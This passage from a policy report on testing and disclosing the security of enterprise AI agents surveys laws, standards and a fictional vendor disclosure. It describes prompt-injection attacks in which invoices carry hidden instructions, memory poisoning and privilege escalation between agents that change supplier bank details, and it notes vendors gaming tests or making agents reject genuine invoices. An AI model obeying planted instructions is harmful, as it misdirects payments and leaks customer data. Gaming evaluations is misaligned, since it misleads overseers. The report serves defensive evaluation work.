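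Supervisors also select larger or more important firms for threat-led penetration tests, normally every three years. Specialists first study which criminals or states might attack the firm and how. Red teamers then imitate those attackers against live systems for at least twelve weeks. Afterwards, the firm reviews the attacks with the testers and plans its repairs.

Of the laws described here, DORA requires the most realistic testing, because the tests cover the firm's own permissions, staff and approval procedures. The firm proposes which functions to test, and the supervisor checks the choice. The testers might not attack an AI agent, but threat intelligence like Sublime Security's report of invoices with hidden instructions would be a good reason to do so.

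DORA also requires financial firms to ensure that any vendor running a system within the test's scope takes part, and contracts for critical functions must require the vendor's cooperation. When a live test could harm the vendor's other customers, several financial firms can share one test of the vendor.

The firm sends its supervisor a summary of the findings and its repair plans, and receives an attestation that it carried out the test properly. The results stay private, so a manufacturer that uses the same agent gets no copy.

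### Standards a tester can use

None of these laws contains a detailed test for agents, so testers have to find their methods elsewhere. OWASP, the software security non-profit, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Several entries match parts of the test plan for the accounts-payable agent. "Agent goal hijack" covers an invoice that redirects the agent. "Memory and context poisoning" covers a planted note that a later job retrieves. "Identity and privilege abuse" and "insecure inter-agent communication" cover a help-desk agent that gets a more privileged agent to change the vendor file. "Human-agent trust exploitation" covers a misleading summary that persuades an employee to approve the change.

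Testers can use the list to check whether they have missed a kind of attack. It does not set a number of attempts or an acceptable success rate, and a vendor can cite it without having tested anything. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* maps 51 generative AI vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST's, ISO's and the AI Act. A tester could use it to explain to an auditor which control a successful attack calls into question.

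ETSI, a European standards organisation, published EN 304 223 in early 2026. It sets baseline security requirements for AI systems in 13 principles that run from design to retirement. Developers should test a system before release, and the organisation that operates it should test it again before deployment. The standard recommends using independent testers with skills relevant to AI, and recommends that developers share their findings with the operator. For an enterprise agent, that would mean giving customers the test results. Companies can adopt the standard voluntarily, or customers can require it by contract. Following it does not automatically satisfy the AI Act, because only standards that the European Commission has formally recognised for that purpose give a presumption of compliance.

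Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises companies to limit what an agent can access before they deploy it and to decide which actions need a person's approval. It recommends testing whether the agent completes its task, follows policy and calls tools correctly, and testing the whole workflow instead of just the final answer. It also recommends repeating the tests, because agents' behaviour varies, and testing agents together as well as separately. The framework is voluntary and covers ordinary failures as much as attacks, so it suits cases such as a genuine change of bank details that the agent must enter correctly.

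The joint guidance that six agencies from five countries issued in May 2026 is also advice, but it may still have legal consequences. A regulator or court deciding whether a company took reasonable care could ask why the company ignored its national cyber security agency's published warning about privilege escalation.

### Duties to publish test results

None of the standards or laws in the table requires a vendor to publish how often attacks on its agent succeed. The closest provisions are the AI Act's public register, which could provide some information about hiring and credit agents from December 2027, and the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to publish information about vulnerabilities once they are fixed.

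California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest model developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model, and to describe the role of outside evaluators. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so a supplier payment sent to the wrong account would not count. Other countries and industry regulators may have stricter rules, but a buyer of an ordinary invoice agent can expect to get test results only if the contract requires them.

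| Instrument | Who is bound | Testing required | Disclosure required, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's agent initiative, identity paper and overlays | Nobody | No | None |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Yes, before using high-impact AI | A public inventory of AI uses, without test results |
| FTC Act and False Claims Act | Companies that make claims to customers or the government | No | None, but claims must be true |
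| California's frontier AI law | The largest model developers | Assessment of catastrophic risks | Summaries to the public |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Mainly vendors | Yes, against thresholds the vendor sets | Test reports to authorities on request; tested level of security to customers and, for most Annex III business uses, a public register |
| AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Model developers | Yes, for systemic risks | Documentation and serious incidents to the AI Office |
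| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of installed software and the remote services it needs | Yes, regularly, from December 2027 | Exploited vulnerabilities to authorities and affected users; fixed vulnerabilities to the public from December 2027 |
| NIS2 | Medium-sized and large cloud providers | Yes, as the provider's own policy sets out | Significant incidents to authorities and sometimes customers |
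| GDPR | Anyone who processes personal data | Yes, as appropriate to the risk | Breaches to regulators and sometimes the people affected |
| DORA | Financial firms, and their vendors through contracts | Yes, yearly; threat-led tests for selected firms | Summary of threat-led tests to the supervisor |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Recommended | Findings to the system's operator, as a recommendation |
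| OWASP's list, Singapore's framework and the six agencies' guidance | Nobody | Advice only | None |

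## What should a vendor disclose about a security evaluation?

The laws described so far do not require a vendor to publish how often attacks on its agent succeed, so a buyer who wants to know has to ask. A buyer who asks about security in general will probably get a general answer, such as "we are SOC 2 certified and penetration tested". The table lists eleven specific things to ask for and the mistake a buyer could make without each one.

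| Item | Possible mistake without it |
|---|---|
| Product and model version | Applying a result for one model to a product that now runs another |
| Tools and permissions | Letting the agent edit bank details because of a test in which it could only draft invoices |
| Attacker's position | Treating hostile messages in a chat window as a test of emailed invoices |
| Attempt budget | Giving ten failed attacks as much weight as ten thousand |
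| Results by type of harm | Accepting a low average that conceals misdirected payments |
| Exclusions and checks | Assuming that the testers tried every route, or that their attacks reached the agent |
| Tester and payment | Treating a firm that depends on the vendor as independent |
| Date | Mistaking an old test for a recent one |
| Unresolved findings | Assuming that the vendor fixed everything |
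| Fixes and retests | Trusting a repair that nobody has tried to get around |
| Triggers for a new test | Relying on a result after the product has changed |

### Support for these items

Official guidance does not yet cover this kind of disclosure. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, completed its first guidance on evaluations in July but left out red teaming and tests of agents. The network will give particular attention to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft that covers agent systems, but only for automated benchmarks. The best support for the list therefore comes from proposals written for other purposes.

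The most detailed of these, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The criteria cover the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, the uncertainty in the results and the type of attacker the developer has in mind. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly simple to extend the criteria to cyber security, but they warn that the current version is not sufficient for red teaming. The criteria also apply only to reporting, so a vendor could meet all of them by accurately reporting a poor test.

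A vendor should disclose an agent's tools as well as its model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators describe the tools, the safeguards and the software around the model. Practitioners quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) want each agent to have an "agent card", similar to a nutrition label, that lists its tools, its level of autonomy and evidence of least privilege. *AGENT-O* (2026) proposes a comparable card for health care that also covers the agent's limitations and how it was evaluated.

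Software developers also use the term "agent card" to mean a file that helps one agent find and contact another in the A2A protocol, an open standard for connecting agents. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) explains that the publisher can sign this file, which lets others confirm who issued it and that nobody has altered it. The signature does not show that any security claims in the file are true.

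OpenAI suggests describing the attempt budget by reporting the number of attempts, the time and the cost, including the expected cost per success. If an attack works once in 200 tries and each email costs a cent, a success costs the attacker about $2, which is very little compared with a misdirected supplier payment. OpenAI is the subject of such evaluations, so it has an interest in how they are reported. But the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends sharing much of the same information in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED). The institute also recommends that evaluators say whether they were imitating a typical user or a malicious one, and whether that user had one try or hundreds.

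OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends reporting success rates instead of a single pass or fail. ISED also asks for a confidence interval. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly might score from 74% to 89% on similar questions, so a competitor's score of 87% would not prove that the competitor was better.

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) shows why security evaluations need checks. Attacks on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, appeared to succeed 62.8% of the time, but the rate fell to 0% after the researchers corrected their test software. Many of the planted instructions had never reached the model, and the scoring was faulty. In the corrected test, the model read the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks and obeyed it in none. The original errors made the model look less secure than it was, but undelivered attacks could also make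 a weak agent look secure. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to report any kind of threat they did not test and to treat the gap as a finding.

Evaluators seldom explain how the developer selected and paid them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) graded 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 0 to 2 for how thoroughly they covered each subject. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for how the developer selected and paid them. *Audit Cards* also asks evaluators to state what would make their results obsolete, such as a new component or a different use, which supports the last item in the table.

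Cloud providers that sell to the US government already have to publish some of this. FedRAMP's *Certification Data Sharing* (2026) requires them to list the services their certification covers, using the same names as in their marketing. They must also name their current assessor and give the date of their next report. A similar rule for enterprise agents would make it obvious when a vendor had left a new agent out of a test.

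Large customers have also asked for better evidence. Patrick Opet is the chief information security officer of JPMorganChase, the largest American bank. In *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025), he called for "continuous, demonstrable evidence that controls are working effectively" instead of reliance on annual compliance checks. He names AI agents among the services spreading risk and objects to hidden dependence on suppliers' own suppliers, which is a good reason to ask an agent vendor whose model it uses. He doesn't ask for published test results, and a smaller customer could not expect as much attention from vendors.

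Buyers can also use the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, a guide to choosing red-teaming firms. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, the guide recommends measuring how often an agent makes unsafe tool calls, explaining what each failure would mean for the business, and rejecting scores that nobody can reproduce.

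This evidence comes close to supporting asking vendors to report results separately for each type of harm, but the categories for an invoice agent, such as changed bank details and leaked prices, are inferred from what the agent can do. Two other disclosures are based mainly on the history of enterprise products. Salesforce's penetration test summaries omit findings, so a vendor should disclose any that remain unresolved. SalesBleed got around the fix for ForcedLeak, so a vendor should also say whether anyone retested a fix with new attacks as well as the old one.

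### A model disclosure

The table shows what a vendor might publish about an accounts-payable agent. Everything in it is fictional, including the numbers.

| Item | Example disclosure (invented) |
|---|---|
| Product and model version | Invoice Agent 4.2, with Model M (release of 1 September 2026) and our email filter switched on |
| Tools and permissions | The agent could read the accounts mailbox, draft invoices, edit the vendor file (including bank details) and reply to suppliers. It could not release payments. Nobody had to approve its edits |
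| Attacker's position | An outsider who can email the mailbox and has practised on another copy of the product |
| Attempt budget | Two testers worked for 15 days. For each of three goals, they wrote 30 attacks for this agent and tried each one 20 times |
| Results by type of harm | Changed a supplier's bank details: 9 of 600 attempts (1.5%), using 2 of the 30 attacks. Sent one supplier's data to another: 24 of 600 (4%), using 5 of the 30 attacks. Created a false supplier: 0 of 600. When nobody attacked it, the agent entered 192 of 200 invoices correctly |
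| Exclusions and checks | Logs confirm that the agent read the planted text in every attempt. The testers did not try instructions stored for later jobs or messages from other agents |
| Tester and payment | We chose Firm T and paid it a fixed fee, about 4% of its yearly income. We could correct factual errors but could not stop publication |
| Date | 7 to 25 September 2026, with a retest from 19 to 21 October |
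| Fixes and retests | The finance system now holds every change to bank details until an employee confirms it by phone. In 200 attempts with new attacks, no record changed without confirmation. A new filter checks replies for other suppliers' data, but 2 of 200 new attempts (1%) got past it |
| Unresolved findings | The remaining leak through replies. Customers can prevent it by switching replies off |
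| Triggers for a new test | A new model, a new tool, wider default permissions or a change to either fix. Otherwise these results expire on 31 March 2027 |

The results for each attack are more informative than the headline rates. All nine changes to bank details came from two attacks, which the testers tried 40 times in total, for a combined success rate of 22.5%. A criminal who discovered one of them while practising would have a much better chance than the headline rate of 1.5%.

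The clean retest is fairly weak evidence by itself. With no successes in 200 independent attempts, the true success rate could still be about 1.5%, the same as before the fix. The better reason for confidence is that the finance system now blocks any unconfirmed change, whatever the model proposes. A customer who turns off the phone confirmation should use the September results instead.

The vendor could have called this product "SOC 2 certified and penetration tested" both before and after the repairs. A finance director who knew only that could not decide whether to keep the phone confirmation or whether to let the agent reply to suppliers. With the fuller disclosure, the director would have good reason to keep the confirmation and to turn off replies until the vendor fixes the leak.

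### Three levels of access

A vendor can publish everything in the model disclosure without revealing the text of any attack, but some readers need more detail. ISED distinguishes between the general public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the system's developer, who may need every detail to fix a flaw. For an enterprise agent, customers also need their own level of disclosure.

| | Public summary | Full report under confidentiality | Regulator or shared assessor |
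|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Anyone | Customers and serious buyers | A regulator, or a firm that several customers hire together |
| Contents | The eleven items | The methods, the logs and a description of each successful attack | The full report, the working attacks and a test installation |
| Main use | Comparing products | Choosing settings and judging the remaining risk | Repeating tests and checking the summary |
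| Main weakness | Readers cannot tell whether the vendor left anything out | Customers may not be allowed to compare what they learn | Everyone else has to trust the assessor |

The third level can make the first more credible. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company publish a summary of its audit with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. McCaslin and colleagues let a developer leave hazardous details out of a public report if an independent body has seen them and contributes a statement. An agent vendor could also ask its assessor to confirm that the summary reflects every test of the product that year, not just the best one.

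The American government already uses the middle level on a large scale. FedRAMP says cloud providers can share their security documents with federal agencies through their own trust centres and will decide how to protect sensitive commercial information. Agencies should get documents faster, but providers gain more control over access. A private buyer has less leverage than a federal agency, so its contract should guarantee access to the full report, including for the finance staff who will configure the agent.

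Buyers also have to decide how to interpret information missing from a vendor's disclosure. EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, a project that collects evaluation results, treats a missing field as "a claim not made", not as an error. That seems fair when nobody has asked the vendor for the information. But Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses them access without a good reason. A buyer could reasonably do the same if a vendor refuses to say whether its testers ever sent the agent a malicious email.

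### Objections to disclosure

The risk of helping attackers justifies withholding working attacks, but not dates, permissions or success rates. FedRAMP's *Authorization Data Sharing* similarly requires providers to share enough for an agency to make a decision, but advises them to leave out details likely to help someone break in. Unresolved findings are the hardest case. If the vendor in the example announced that replies still leak data, it would show criminals where to concentrate. This justifies delaying publication but not withholding the finding permanently, because the vendor could tell customers first and give them time to switch replies off.

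Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that those conclusions expire automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. They would check more often when change is faster, with occasional deep reviews, extra reviews after major changes and constant automated monitoring. An agent vendor could run a short set of attacks before every release and hire outside testers twice a year.

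Customers would also need to hear about changes. Sheppard Mullin's *FedRAMP 20x Update on Significant Change Process and Assessment Scope Standards* describes a 2025 draft rule that would let cloud providers make significant changes through a new notification process, without the government's prior approval. Agent vendors could likewise notify customers of a new model without giving each one a veto. The objection remains serious for a vendor that changes models every month. Its last thorough test will usually have covered an older version, but the customer is still better off knowing that.

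A third concern is that vendors will optimise for the test. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that people who have to meet a target tend to pursue the number and neglect its purpose. An agent vendor might train its product to ignore the phrases in last year's attacks, or make it so cautious that it rejects genuine invoices. Testers can write new attacks each time and report how much useful work the agent completes. ISED recommends keeping much of a test set private, because developers could train on anything public. Brundage and colleagues add that companies should promise not to train on an evaluator's private material. However, outsiders cannot repeat a test they have not seen, which is another reason to give a shared assessor access. The concern applies most strongly to rankings based on a single published score, and buyers should be wary of them.

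Small vendors may not be able to afford much testing. The example took two people 15 days. At a hypothetical $2,000 per person per day, that would cost $60,000, ten times what Delve charged DeepDelver's employer for its whole compliance package. Cheaper tests can still be useful. NIST notes that automated benchmarks may suit organisations short of time, money or expertise. France's AI evaluation institute, as summarised by UK AISI, advises evaluators with few resources to identify the decision their work should inform, then start with light tests and go deeper only if those find something.

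Reporting a test takes far less work than running one. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to their own criteria and found that a few sentences were often enough. A small vendor can truthfully write "one developer tried 50 published attacks over two days", and a buyer can judge how much that testing is worth. ISED thinks disclosure should be proportionate to a system's risk, but a small company's agent can misdirect a payment as easily as a large company's. A vendor that cannot afford to test an agent's ability to edit bank details could remove that ability until it can afford the test. Cost can therefore justify a shallow test of a low-risk agent, but the vendor should still disclose what it tested.

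Liability is the hardest objection to answer. If the vendor in the example publishes the 1.5% and a customer later loses money, the customer's lawyers can argue that the vendor knew its product was unsafe. A vendor that never tested, or never published, may look less culpable, especially since American law punishes false security claims more than silence. But a precise statement that includes its conditions is harder to attack as misleading than a promise of "enterprise-grade security". A customer who received a warning also can't easily claim that the vendor hid the danger.

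Concealment can also be expensive. McCaslin and colleagues write that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Merck later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits over Vioxx.

Testers face legal risk too. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor usually has much less money than the company it examines, and may turn down the riskiest systems for fear of a lawsuit. They favour legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice, provided victims still have someone to sue. A similar protection for vendors that publish accurate results might encourage disclosure, but it would be hard to write without also excusing vendors that publish a flaw and then neglect it. Until the law changes, a cautious vendor has reason to say little. Large buyers can offset that reason by asking every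 bidder for the same disclosure, so that a silent vendor risks losing the sale.

### Who should disclose what

No single company knows everything that belongs in the disclosure. The model developer cannot describe the risk to a vendor file it has never seen, but it knows which version it supplied, how often attacks hijacked that version, and which safeguards were active during those attacks. It should publish all three, giving the hijacking rate for different numbers of attempts, and warn platform vendors before changing or retiring a version.

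The platform vendor should write the main disclosure, because it chooses the model, the tools and the default permissions. It should have the finished product tested rather than only pass on the developer's system card. When it changes the model or finds a new flaw, it should tell customers directly. Opet also wants suppliers to provide secure default settings and let customers manage the controls they need. The vendor of an agent therefore needs to explain which test results depend on which settings, as the example does for phone confirmation.

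The deployer has to compare the tested configuration with its own. If it has connected another mailbox or given the agent wider permissions, it should test those changes or ask the vendor to. It should show the results to its auditor, its insurer and any client whose payments depend on the agent, but it has little reason to publish them, because they would mostly help someone planning to steal from it. A bookkeeping firm that uses the agent in the example could tell its clients: "We run version 4.2 with phone confirmation on and replies off, and nobody has tested it with our own approval rules."
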